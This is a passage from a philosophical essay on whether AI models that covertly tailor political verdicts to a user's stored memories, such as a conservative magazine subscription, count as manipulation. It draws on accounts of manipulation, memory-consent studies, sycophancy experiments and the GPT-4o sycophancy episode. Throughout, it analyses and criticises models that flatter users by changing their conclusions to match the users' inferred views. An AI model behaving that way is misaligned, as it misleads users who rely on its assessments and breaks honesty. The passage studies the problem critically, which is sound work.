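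Arguing this way uninvited has its own problems. In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton agree with Wong that hiding one's beliefs would be bad faith, but they point out that a sincere speaker can still seem insincere. Believers may suspect bias, or find it arrogant of an outsider to explain their religion to them. The disclaimer can make things worse, since a speaker who says they think a belief is false, and then argues from it, may seem to have little respect for it. Stevens and Clayton would rather have fellow believers make these arguments.

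Their worry applies to case (d), where the model announces that it has fitted its answer to the user's conservative views. If the user only helped with the Republican club's speech as a favour to a cousin, the announcement is wrong and presumptuous. In case (b) the user names the viewpoint, which they may not share, so the model doesn't have to guess their politics.

### Consent and transparency

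When a user asks for the conservative case and gets it, there is both consent and transparency, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the answer acceptable. The table treats the two separately. Case (b) counts as disclosed because the user's request appears directly above the answer.

| | Disclosed when the user reads the answer | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Case (b): the user asks for the conservative case. | A user switches on a setting called "Always take my side", and the answers carry no label. |
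| | | A student asks for libertarian answers in March, forgets, and asks about the minimum wage in October. |
| Not requested | Case (d): the answer opens by stating that the model fitted it to the user's apparent views. | Case (c): the stored memory changes the verdict, and the answer makes no mention of it. |

In March, while preparing for a debating contest, the student typed, "From now on, answer as a libertarian would," and the assistant stored the instruction. In October the student sincerely wants to know whether the increase is a good idea, and the assistant says it is a bad one. The student once asked for exactly this slant, but now misunderstands the answer just as the user in case (c) does. The old request mainly affects who is to blame. The company can fairly reply that its assistant followed the student's instruction, though the student could reply that the instruction was for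 a contest that ended months ago. The assistant could easily clear up the misunderstanding by starting its answer with "From a libertarian viewpoint, as you asked in March".

A user who switched on "Always take my side" last week and remembers doing so is better placed, since they know to expect agreement even without a label. But they may have been thinking of arguments with a landlord or a sister. They may never have imagined that the setting would apply to the minimum wage, where the model has to infer their side from the magazine and the speech. Consent requires knowing roughly what one is authorising, so this user has consented to agreement in general but perhaps not to the model changing its verdict on a political question.

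Consent is sometimes enough without disclosure. In many drug trials, patients agree not to be told whether their pill contains the drug. A user could make a similar arrangement by asking the model to include some one-sided answers in the next month's conversations, without pointing them out, as practice in spotting them. Those answers would not wrong the user, who agreed to both the bias and the lack of warning and knows that the arrangement still applies. The student, by contrast, never asked the assistant to keep quiet about the libertarian viewpoint.

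Silence about personalization is sometimes harmless because the user isn't relying on the answer as an assessment. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. Participants distinguished between a companion using something it remembers and announcing that it remembers. One described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. Explaining the gesture's origin would probably have spoiled the moment, and the user already knew they were in a story. But users who agree to a companion having a memory may not welcome every use of it. In another scene, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. The participant who had described the gesture complained that the character "cannot tell which memories fit which moment".

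In case (d), transparency matters most, because a user who reads the opening sentence is unlikely to mistake the verdict for an independent opinion. The sentence still falls short of Rawls's condition, because it doesn't explain why the model fitted the answer, and a reader could take "fitted" to mean only the wording or the examples. It would be clearer to add that the verdict would have been "good idea" without the earlier chats.

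Even with that addition, the user in case (d) hasn't got what they asked for. A café that serves clearly labelled coffee to a customer who ordered tea hasn't deceived the customer, but it hasn't filled the order either. The model also drew on facts about the user's politics that the user hadn't offered for this purpose. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, list personalisation and opacity as separate factors that aggravate the problem of manipulative technology, and the opening sentence in case (d) removes only the opacity. They also leave open whether somebody can be manipulated "out in the open". The model could avoid both complaints by first asking whether the user wants its own assessment or the conservative case, since the user would then have requested whichever one it gave.

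Case (c) lacks both consent and transparency, and adding transparency fixes more of what is wrong with it. Adding a disclosure gives us case (d), where the user gets an unwanted answer but knows it was tailored. Adding only an old request gives us the student's case, and the student is as misled as the user in case (c). So transparency matters more when we ask whether the model is manipulating someone, at least if manipulation is hidden influence. Consent matters more to whether users get the service they asked for and whether the model may use what it knows about them in this way. A fresh request is so effective because it normally provides both.

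### Does switching on memory count as consent?

The evidence on how memories get stored makes it doubtful that the user in case (c) consented by accepting the terms of service or leaving the memory on, as a company could argue. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about the study's participants. Only 84, or 4 percent, came with an explicit request from the user. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently. But OpenAI writes in documentation they quote that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask".

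*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same proportion, with direct commands from users accounting for 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates. It contrasts this with OpenAI's assurance, in an FAQ from about February 2026, that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Being able to view and delete memories gives users some control, but *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, warns that this isn't enough when memory is on by default and the systems store more than users can see. If case (c) happened in ChatGPT, it would probably have stored the magazine subscription without the user deciding that it should.

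Even a user who deliberately saved a fact about themselves hasn't agreed to get a different verdict on the minimum wage because of it. Permission to store a fact, permission to use it to suggest articles and permission to change opinions because of it are separate. A patient who tells a hospital their religion so that the kitchen can plan their meals hasn't authorised the doctors to choose a diagnosis that members of that religion would like.

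General terms of service have a similar weakness. An invented but typical-sounding clause is "We may use your information to personalise your experience." Most people would expect this to cover a preference for short answers, or a vegetarian's recipes. It would also be true of an assistant that varied its tone but never its conclusions, so even a careful reader can't tell whether theirs changes its conclusions too. If a company instead wrote, "On political questions, our assistant gives you the conclusions that people like you tend to hold", anyone who read this and signed up would have consented about as well as a person can, though some months later they might be in the student's position.

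The company could also reply that people often consent to personal treatment tacitly, as when a regular customer doesn't object to the waiter bringing their usual coffee. But the usual coffee is the right one because the customer likes it, whereas a user's politics don't settle whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Nor can the company rely on a prediction that users would have agreed if asked, since that isn't the same as having their permission.

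*FORGETMENOT* recommends that a system show a brief notice when it stores something, stating the category of information, its purpose, how long it will be kept and the risks. For riskier categories, it would require consent, stronger authentication or restricted access. These proposals are about privacy, but stating the purpose would also help users object to tailored opinions. If a notice read, "Saved: subscribes to a conservative magazine. Purpose: suggesting articles", the user would have grounds for complaint if the system used that fact to change its opinion on wages.

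### What the model's agreement is worth

If an adviser always agrees with a user, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. But a model may tailor only some of its opinions, in which case its agreement is some evidence, though weaker than a user unaware of the tailoring would think.

To put numbers on this, suppose again that the question has a right answer, and that the user leans one way but gives the view only even odds of being true. An independent adviser agrees with a true view 80 percent of the time and with a false one 30 percent of the time. If this adviser agrees, the user's confidence should rise to

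$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3}\approx 0.73.$$

Another adviser simply mirrors the user in three cases out of four and judges independently in the fourth. It agrees with a true view 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95 percent of the time, and with a false one 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 82.5 percent of the time. Its agreement justifies a confidence of only

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.825}\approx 0.54.$$

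To restate the same figures as counts of people, suppose there are 400 users, 200 with a true view and 200 with a false one.

| | Independent adviser | Adviser that mirrors in three cases of four |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a true view who hear agreement | 160 | 190 |
| Users with a false view who hear agreement | 60 | 165 |
| Share of users hearing agreement who are right | 73% | 54% |
| Users with a true view who hear disagreement | 40 | 10 |
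| Users with a false view who hear disagreement | 140 | 35 |
| Share of users hearing disagreement who are wrong | 78% | 78% |

A user who starts at 50 percent confidence and doesn't know that the adviser mirrors them will move to 73 percent, when they should move only to 54. A user who asked for the viewpoint knows that the adviser would have given the same verdict whether or not it was true, so they don't count it as evidence and stay at 50. A user who has heard that assistants tend to agree with people, but not how often, would have to estimate the rate. Formal models of such users address this problem.

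The mirroring adviser's disagreement is as informative as the independent adviser's, because the mirroring adviser disagrees only when it has judged for itself. But it warns only 35 of the 200 users who were wrong, while the independent adviser would have warned 140, so 105 users miss a correction.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyses the extreme version of this. He asks how much a layperson should learn from a second expert who agrees with the first, and describes a "non-discriminating reflector", who is as likely to follow the first expert's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Agreement from such a person adds nothing, however often they follow the first expert. In case (c) the first opinion is the user's own, and the model may be the reflector. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that isn't true in general,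 and that his formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The figures above don't depend on any such principle, since they follow from how often each adviser agrees with true and false views. The mirroring adviser in those figures isn't quite a non-discriminating reflector, because it judges for itself a quarter of the time.

Goldman also describes how an adviser's agreement can count as evidence even when the adviser already knows the person's opinion. The adviser hears the person's reasons, looks for objections the person hadn't considered, and agrees only if those objections fail. A model could therefore know that a user is conservative and still offer a worthwhile second opinion, as long as it would have disagreed if the objections had held up.

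People can allow for an adviser's slant once they know about it. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a favourable study can trust it less. The user in case (b) can likewise discount the conservative verdict and still learn from the arguments. If the model's best conservative case rests on one doubtful assumption about small firms, that is some evidence that the increase is a good idea.

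## Accounts on which hiddenness is not the fault

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but doesn't have to be, using a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father doesn't want his daughter to go on holiday to New York because he thinks it is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Most people would call this manipulation, even though he does it openly and she may know exactly what he is doing. If Klenk is right, the model's silence about the stored memory isn't what makes case (c) manipulation, and admitting to the tailoring in the opening sentence of case (d) may not make the answer any less manipulative.

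### Manipulation in plain sight

Another of Klenk's cases comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly wants her to relapse, and drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. She relapses and loses the promotion as a result. Klenk also describes a marketing expert, about to turn thirty, who sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, and she does her best to ignore the ads, but she still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

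Not everyone will share these intuitions. Susser and colleagues describe a martini drinker who faces almost the same temptation, and they deny that this is manipulation, since the drinker can see the temptation. In addition, the rival in Gorin's story is trying to ruin somebody, so we could easily mistake our disapproval of the sabotage for a judgement about manipulation.

Guilt trips are harder to dismiss. Jongepier and Klenk list some replies that a defender of the hidden-influence view could give, such as classing an open guilt trip as coercion, or requiring only that the manipulator intends to hide the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal, that the manipulator's intention must be hidden even if the influence isn't, and objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. In an earlier version of the guilt trip, from Barnhill's workshop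 draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the father talks about danger but really wants his daughter to save her money, so he hides his real reason. The father in the later version hides nothing and still seems manipulative.

Klenk also argues that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert or lucky the target is. Susser and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of what is going on. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of the car, and the buyer sees through it, then on the hidden-influence view no manipulation took place, which Klenk finds odd. He adds that the view would put some of the blame on victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by noticing it, and would encourage governments to educate the public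 instead of regulating the manipulators.

The complaint about alertness is partly a dispute about the word "manipulate", which, like "deceive", may apply only when the attempt succeeds. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it hasn't deceived anyone. Barnhill rejects the hidden-influence view but still thinks that manipulation has to succeed. Victims also aren't to blame for every wrong they could have prevented, just as a homeowner with a cheap lock isn't to blame for a burglary. The worry about policy is more serious, because a company could deal with case (c) by publicising its use of personalisation without changing the model.

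### Indifference to reasons

In place of hiddenness, Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. He first called this "careless influence". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) changed the term to "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

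So a manipulator can give people good reasons. In another of Gorin's examples, a politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they work on these voters. Klenk counts this as manipulation because the politician would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better.

The answer in case (c) may have come about in much the same way. If preference-based training taught the model to agree with people, it did so by rewarding the model for getting approval, and agreement was a way to get it. A model can also get approval by showing people good reasons. But this user would have liked the verdict "bad idea" whether or not the evidence supported it, and a stranger got the opposite verdict from the same evidence. The arguments about jobs and small firms may be sound, but the model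 gave them because they led to a conclusion this user was likely to approve of.

Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the same influence would have been chosen even if it hadn't revealed any reasons. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends notifications called "Mindful Moments". If the designers would have chosen these anyway, because they get people to use the app more, the notifications are manipulative. (Klenk's text reverses the answers to this question, but his definition makes the intended one clear.) For case (c), the answer a stranger would get provides a rough version of the test, rough because that answer also comes from a model trained for approval, though not this particular reader's.

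A defender of the model could reply that people with different values have different reasons. Someone who cares most about the freedom of small firms may have a reason to oppose the increase that someone who cares most about low pay doesn't have, so a tailored verdict might show the user their own reasons. This would be a good defence if the model named the value and explained how the verdict depended on it, for example by saying "If you care most about small firms, this is a bad idea." The model in case (c) doesn't do this, and its only evidence of what the user cares about is a magazine subscription and a speech, which is weak.

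Indifference is very common, so on this account manipulation is equally common. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling would count as manipulation, as would much of what parents do to get small children to put on their coats. He treats "manipulation" as a neutral description and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. A company could therefore agree that case (c) is manipulation in this sense and still ask what is wrong with it. Part of the answer has to come from outside the account, for instance from the fact that the user asked for an assessment and is relying on it.

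### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to somebody adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are beliefs, desires and emotions. Noggle thinks each has ideals, and that somebody acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. We should most want to do what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what is important in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to spend the holidays with, and Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of this because he expects her to give in more easily if she is anxious. What he brings up is true but irrelevant to their decision.

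Noggle rejects definitions on which manipulation happens "behind the back", since people can know that somebody is tempting them and still give in. On his account, manipulation depends on whether the influencer is sincere. A liar asserts what they don't believe, even if it is true. Likewise, a manipulator tries to move people away from what the manipulator thinks they should believe, want or feel. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fears therefore isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than a person who only pretends to be racist.

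Noggle's test has the awkward result that the father in the guilt trip isn't manipulating his daughter. In the version Klenk quotes, he sincerely thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents. Noggle and Klenk also disagree about Gorin's politician, who manipulates voters in Klenk's sense but not in Noggle's. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, she isn't trying to make voters fall short of any ideal, since it is reasonable to accept good arguments for a true conclusion.

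Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but finds it too broad. Barnhill explains why with two invented stories about President George W. Bush. In one, the vice president gets Bush to approve harsh policies by flattering his image of himself as a tough cowboy. In the other, a political adviser tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. Bush falls short of an ideal both times, since nobody should invade a country to win an election, but Barnhill thinks the political adviser is only giving advice. Barnhill therefore adds that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the particular circumstances. Barnhill also excludes plain lying, which Noggle counts as manipulation.

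Two examples about cookies show where Barnhill and Klenk disagree. Someone selling a house bakes cookies so that the smell will make buyers keener, and a baker puts cookies by an open window to draw in passers-by. Barnhill thinks only the house seller is manipulative, because the smell of cookies is a poor reason to buy a house but an acceptable reason to buy cookies. On Klenk's account, the baker is manipulative too if any smell that brought in customers would have suited the baker just as well.

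### The same answers from a human adviser

Noggle's account and Barnhill's draft both require an intention, which a language model may not have. To compare the accounts, suppose for now that a human adviser writes the answers. Customers rate each answer, the adviser's pay depends on the ratings, and the adviser privately favors a moderate increase in the minimum wage. The table shows whether, on each account, the adviser is manipulating the customer.

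| | Hidden influence | Klenk | Noggle | Barnhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case (b): requested and disclosed | No | No | No | No |
| "Always take my side": requested, no label | Not if the customer remembers the setting and knows what it covers | Yes | Only if the adviser wants the customer to believe the verdict | Only if the adviser intentionally misleads the customer, to the customer's cost |
| The student in October: requested, then forgotten | Yes, if the adviser needn't mean to hide anything | No | Not unless the adviser knows that the student has forgotten | Not unless the adviser knows that the student has forgotten |
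| Case (c): neither requested nor disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Case (d): disclosed but not requested | Not if the customer understands the disclosure | Yes, in most versions | Depends on what the adviser is trying to do | Depends on whether the customer is misled anyway |

In case (b), the adviser is showing the customer how conservatives argue and isn't trying to change what the customer thinks of the increase. The student's adviser is still doing much the same, following an instruction the student has forgotten.

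Klenk's account surprisingly implies that the adviser in "Always take my side" manipulates the customer. The adviser does what the customer asked, but it chooses whatever will please the customer, without aiming to show them any reasons. Klenk can add that this manipulation is harmless. But if people can ask to be manipulated, the fact that something is manipulation doesn't by itself give them much to complain about.

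In case (c), the adviser tries to get the customer to believe something that the adviser thinks is false, which is enough for manipulation on Noggle's account. An adviser with no opinion would also be deceiving the customer, because Noggle counts it as deception to assert something you don't believe in order to make others believe it. Nobody can sincerely tell conservatives that the increase is a bad idea and progressives that it is a good one.

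The result is less certain on Barnhill's account. The insincere verdict is a lie rather than manipulation, so any manipulation must come from the one-sided choice of arguments. The customer also may not be worse off, since a single vote rarely decides anything and agreeing with one's friends is pleasant. Still, people are usually better off knowing how strong their case is.

The accounts disagree most about case (d), where the adviser announces a slant that nobody asked for. On the hidden-influence view, the announcement ends the manipulation, provided the customer understands that the verdict would otherwise have been different. For Klenk, the adviser still chose the verdict for the sake of the ratings, and the customer is like the marketing expert who knew why she was seeing advertisements for baby products. The adviser's reason for the announcement could matter, however. An adviser who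 includes it to help the customer judge the arguments isn't wholly indifferent to the customer's reasons, but including it because a lawyer insisted doesn't make the adviser any less indifferent.

On Noggle's account, whether the adviser is manipulating the customer depends on what the adviser hopes will happen. An adviser who wants the customer to discount the verdict isn't trying to mislead anyone, but one who expects the agreement to be persuasive anyway is manipulating the customer openly. On Barnhill's account, the outcome matters too. If the customer properly discounts the verdict, the adviser hasn't manipulated them, whatever the adviser was hoping for.

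### Manipulation without a manipulator

When the adviser is a model rather than a human, it is no longer clear who is manipulating the user. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* begins with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android named Ava pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Ava has a plan, so she would be a manipulator on all four accounts. The model in case (c) need not have a plan, and perhaps nobody at the company wanted it to tell conservatives what they like to hear.

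Many philosophers think manipulation requires an intention. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron, who imagines somebody apologising for manipulating a friend without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people can't manipulate each other by accident. Kate Manne, however, thinks people can manipulate others unwittingly. Susser and colleagues' fuller definition requires somebody to influence the user covertly on purpose. If nobody did so in case (c), the case doesn't meet that definition, however well hidden the tailoring is.

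Noggle's practical reason for requiring an intention is that there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. Because outsiders rarely know what somebody intended, he would rely on people's guilt about their own behaviour more than on blame or punishment. That may be sensible when the manipulator is a sulking partner, but a model may have no conscience to appeal to. Its developers can also test it in a way nobody can test a partner, by giving it the same question a thousand times with different users' memories attached.

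Klenk replaces intention with function. Some companies make subscriptions very hard to cancel, a design that designers call a "roach motel". Its function is to keep customers from leaving, and that explains the design even if no particular person intended it. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) has an example closer to preference-based training. A designer who vaguely wants a "good" website leaves the details to automated testing, which shows different versions to different visitors and keeps whichever brings in the most traffic. The site can end up full of exploitative tricks that the designer never thought of. Many people would call that manipulative, although nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

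Whether tailoring has a function in this sense depends on how it came about. If training strengthened the model's agreement with users because raters liked it, then winning approval explains why the model agrees. But if the model only learned to tailor its opinions from its training text, the tailoring is a by-product with no function of its own, and Klenk's account doesn't clearly apply. A user can't tell which happened, and someone who tests the model only by asking it questions may not be able to either.

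Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separated four questions that arguments about AI manipulation often treat as one: whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. They proposed calling a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change somebody intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", the definition can be applied without deciding whether the system really has intentions. In case (c), training may have supplied the incentive, and the influence is covert. It is less clear that the model acts as if it were trying to change the user, because agreeing with a conservative doesn't change the conservative's opinion. Agreement may make the user more confident, but training for approval would reward it either way. The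 harm from one such answer may be slight, though the definition doesn't require harm. Klenk's 2024 account keeps something like the incentive, in the form of a function, but requires neither intent nor covertness.

Without those conditions, an account can easily count too much as manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most can't understand causes, let alone reasons. That would make even cases (a) and (b) manipulation. But a textbook understands nothing, and it still shows people reasons because its writers chose the contents for that purpose. The same could be true of a language model if its developers trained it to explain things well. Klenk has since said that a key challenge is to avoid classing generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

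### When developers know

A developer who doesn't know that a model tailors its verdicts is like the designer whose software found the exploitative tricks. Once the developer finds out, ignorance no longer excuses leaving the model as it is.

Suppose a company's own tests show that its assistant gives conservatives and progressives opposite verdicts on the minimum wage. The company could fix this but chooses not to, because people rate the assistant more highly when it agrees with them. On Klenk's account, the company itself is now manipulating users, because it keeps the influence for its effectiveness and knows that the influence isn't there to show them reasons. Noggle's account is more lenient, because the company isn't trying to mislead anyone. If the question has a right answer, the company knows that some users are getting the wrong one, but it would be just as happy if every agreeable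 verdict turned out to be true. Noggle stresses that behaviour can be wrong without being manipulation, so knowingly giving people unreliable advice, as this company does, can still be wrong.

Another company might get the same test results, try to train the behaviour away and only partly succeed. If it releases the assistant with a clear warning, it isn't indifferent to its users' reasons, though it is still responsible for a fault it knows about. OpenAI has published a rule that its assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with the user. The rule suggests that OpenAI doesn't want its models to tailor their opinions, but it also means that the company can't claim never to have thought of the possibility.

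A developer may know that language models in general tailor their opinions to users without knowing that its own model does. But researchers have shown that an identity label alone can shift a model's political stance, so every developer has a reason to check. If companies were blamed only for tailoring they knew about, they would do best not to look for it. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for what a reasonable test would have found. How much blame a company deserves would still depend on facts outsiders seldom learn, such as what a remedy would have cost and why the company decided against it.

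### Why covertness might still matter

A defender of the hidden-influence view could give up the definition and still object to covertness. Even if case (c) would be manipulation without it, covertness may make the case worse than open flattery. Barnhill calls covertness "a favorite technique of manipulators", because people are easier to manipulate if they don't notice. Klenk also grants that there is something troubling about leaving people ignorant of matters that concern their lives, though he thinks the fault is that the manipulator doesn't care whether they understand.

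If an assistant began its answer with "You clearly know a lot about economics, and you're right," any user could see the flattery and take the verdict less seriously. The user in case (c) sees no flattery to discount. A friend who overheard open flattery could warn the user, but a friend who reads the answer in case (c) can't easily do that, because they see only an argument about jobs and small firms.

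But open manipulation can be worse in another way. Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can manipulate us without deceiving us. The marketing expert would learn nothing from a warning about the advertisements, and they affect her anyway. In case (c), a user who knew about the tailoring could protect themselves by giving the model's agreement no weight. So the secrecy is a large part of the wrong, provided that people who learn of the tailoring do stop relying on the verdict. If they keep relying on it, they are more like the marketing expert, and disclosure would help them little.

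## The reply that users prefer agreeable answers

A company could admit that its assistant tailors its opinions to users and reply that they like the result. People subscribe to newspapers that share their outlook, and they choose pastors, accountants and friends partly for the same reason. Few people would say that a conservative magazine manipulates the conservatives who pay for it. If those readers also rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them, and keep using it, they seem to be making the same kind of choice.

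The reply is strongest on questions like the minimum wage, where there may be no neutral answer. Batzner and colleagues' German results suggest that the default answer can be slanted too, and a company that gives everybody a slanted default gives many people a slant they didn't choose. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a similar point about ChatGPT's personality, noting that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

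On this view, the conservative verdict that the user didn't ask for in case (c) is attentive service. A good bookseller sets a novel aside for a regular customer without being asked, and perhaps the model has likewise met an unspoken request. Anyone who wants to stop this for the users' own good can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their benefit.

### Advice about quarrels

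The most direct evidence that people like agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 language models with humans. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were publicly downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The team gave the models 11,587 prompts and measured what share of explicit reactions to the user's conduct were approving.

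About 3,000 of the prompts were general requests for advice. People answering these approved of what the user had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time, and Cheng and colleagues reported that the models' approval rate was 48 percent higher. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The remaining prompts described harmful, deceitful or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47 percent of these acts.

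The study's headline finding is that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do. The 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human approval rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. One of these also varied the reply's tone, making it either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The other told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't.

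The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting an approving reply instead of a critical one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, label varied | Live chat about a real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
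| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

People who got approval became surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and they thought better of the adviser. Cheng and colleagues found smaller effects on judgement in the live chats than in the imagined quarrels, but even in the live chats approval raised people's belief that they were right by about 25 percent and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10 percent. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had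 read approval.

According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the approving and critical models as equally objective, and many called the approving model "fair" or "honest". The wording may have helped hide the bias, because models seldom said outright that the user was right. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

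The experiments give only limited support to the company's reply that users prefer agreeable answers. Each participant saw either approving or disapproving replies, so nobody chose between the two. The higher ratings for approval may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Participants also rated the approving replies only about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality.

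### Thumbs up, then complaints

Raters show a similar but uneven preference for answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this preference was often strongest when the user was right. An approving verdict can be correct, and raters are then right to reward it.

Two episodes at OpenAI provide evidence from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

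Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that these users seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. After the release, the public complained, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that Reddit users thought such an agreeable assistant was almost useless. The people who tried it early and those who complained later may not have been the same, so we can't tell whether anyone who liked single answers changed their mind about the model. But the episode shows how a product can win approval for individual answers and still disappoint people who notice the pattern across them.

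The other episode seems to favour the company's side. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and announced the end of GPT-4o, which no longer had the April update but was still known for being agreeable. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that users protested, and that within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the old model for paying customers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people had said they were cancelling their subscriptions. When OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could easily mean 100,000 people, some of whom tried to build copies at home.

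The users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o mostly missed its manner. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces complaints that The Verge had collected. One user had lost "my only friend", and another missed "a voice, a rhythm, and a spark". Others used different models for different jobs and objected that OpenAI had removed the choice overnight. None of these users asked for the return of a model that would change its view of taxes to suit them.

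### Warmth, agreement and tailoring

When a company claims that its users prefer agreeable answers, it may mean that users like a warm tone, like conclusions they already hold, or want the model to change its conclusions to match their profile. Somebody can have any of these preferences without the others. One conservative might enjoy a friendly manner but dislike being humoured. Another might like reading that the increase is a bad idea, but only if the model would have told a progressive the same.

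The August protests are mainly evidence that users like warmth, which a company can provide without changing the model's opinions. OpenAI did something like this with its later models, which let users choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A user who picks a style has also requested it, so the company doesn't have to guess what the user wants.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that people like agreement, because they varied tone and verdict separately. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on how participants rated the reply or on whether they would come back. Tone mattered only in combination with approval, which raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. Participants were therefore responding mostly to the approval itself. Tone also made no significant difference to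 how right they felt, so a company can't make a flattering verdict harmless by delivering it coldly.

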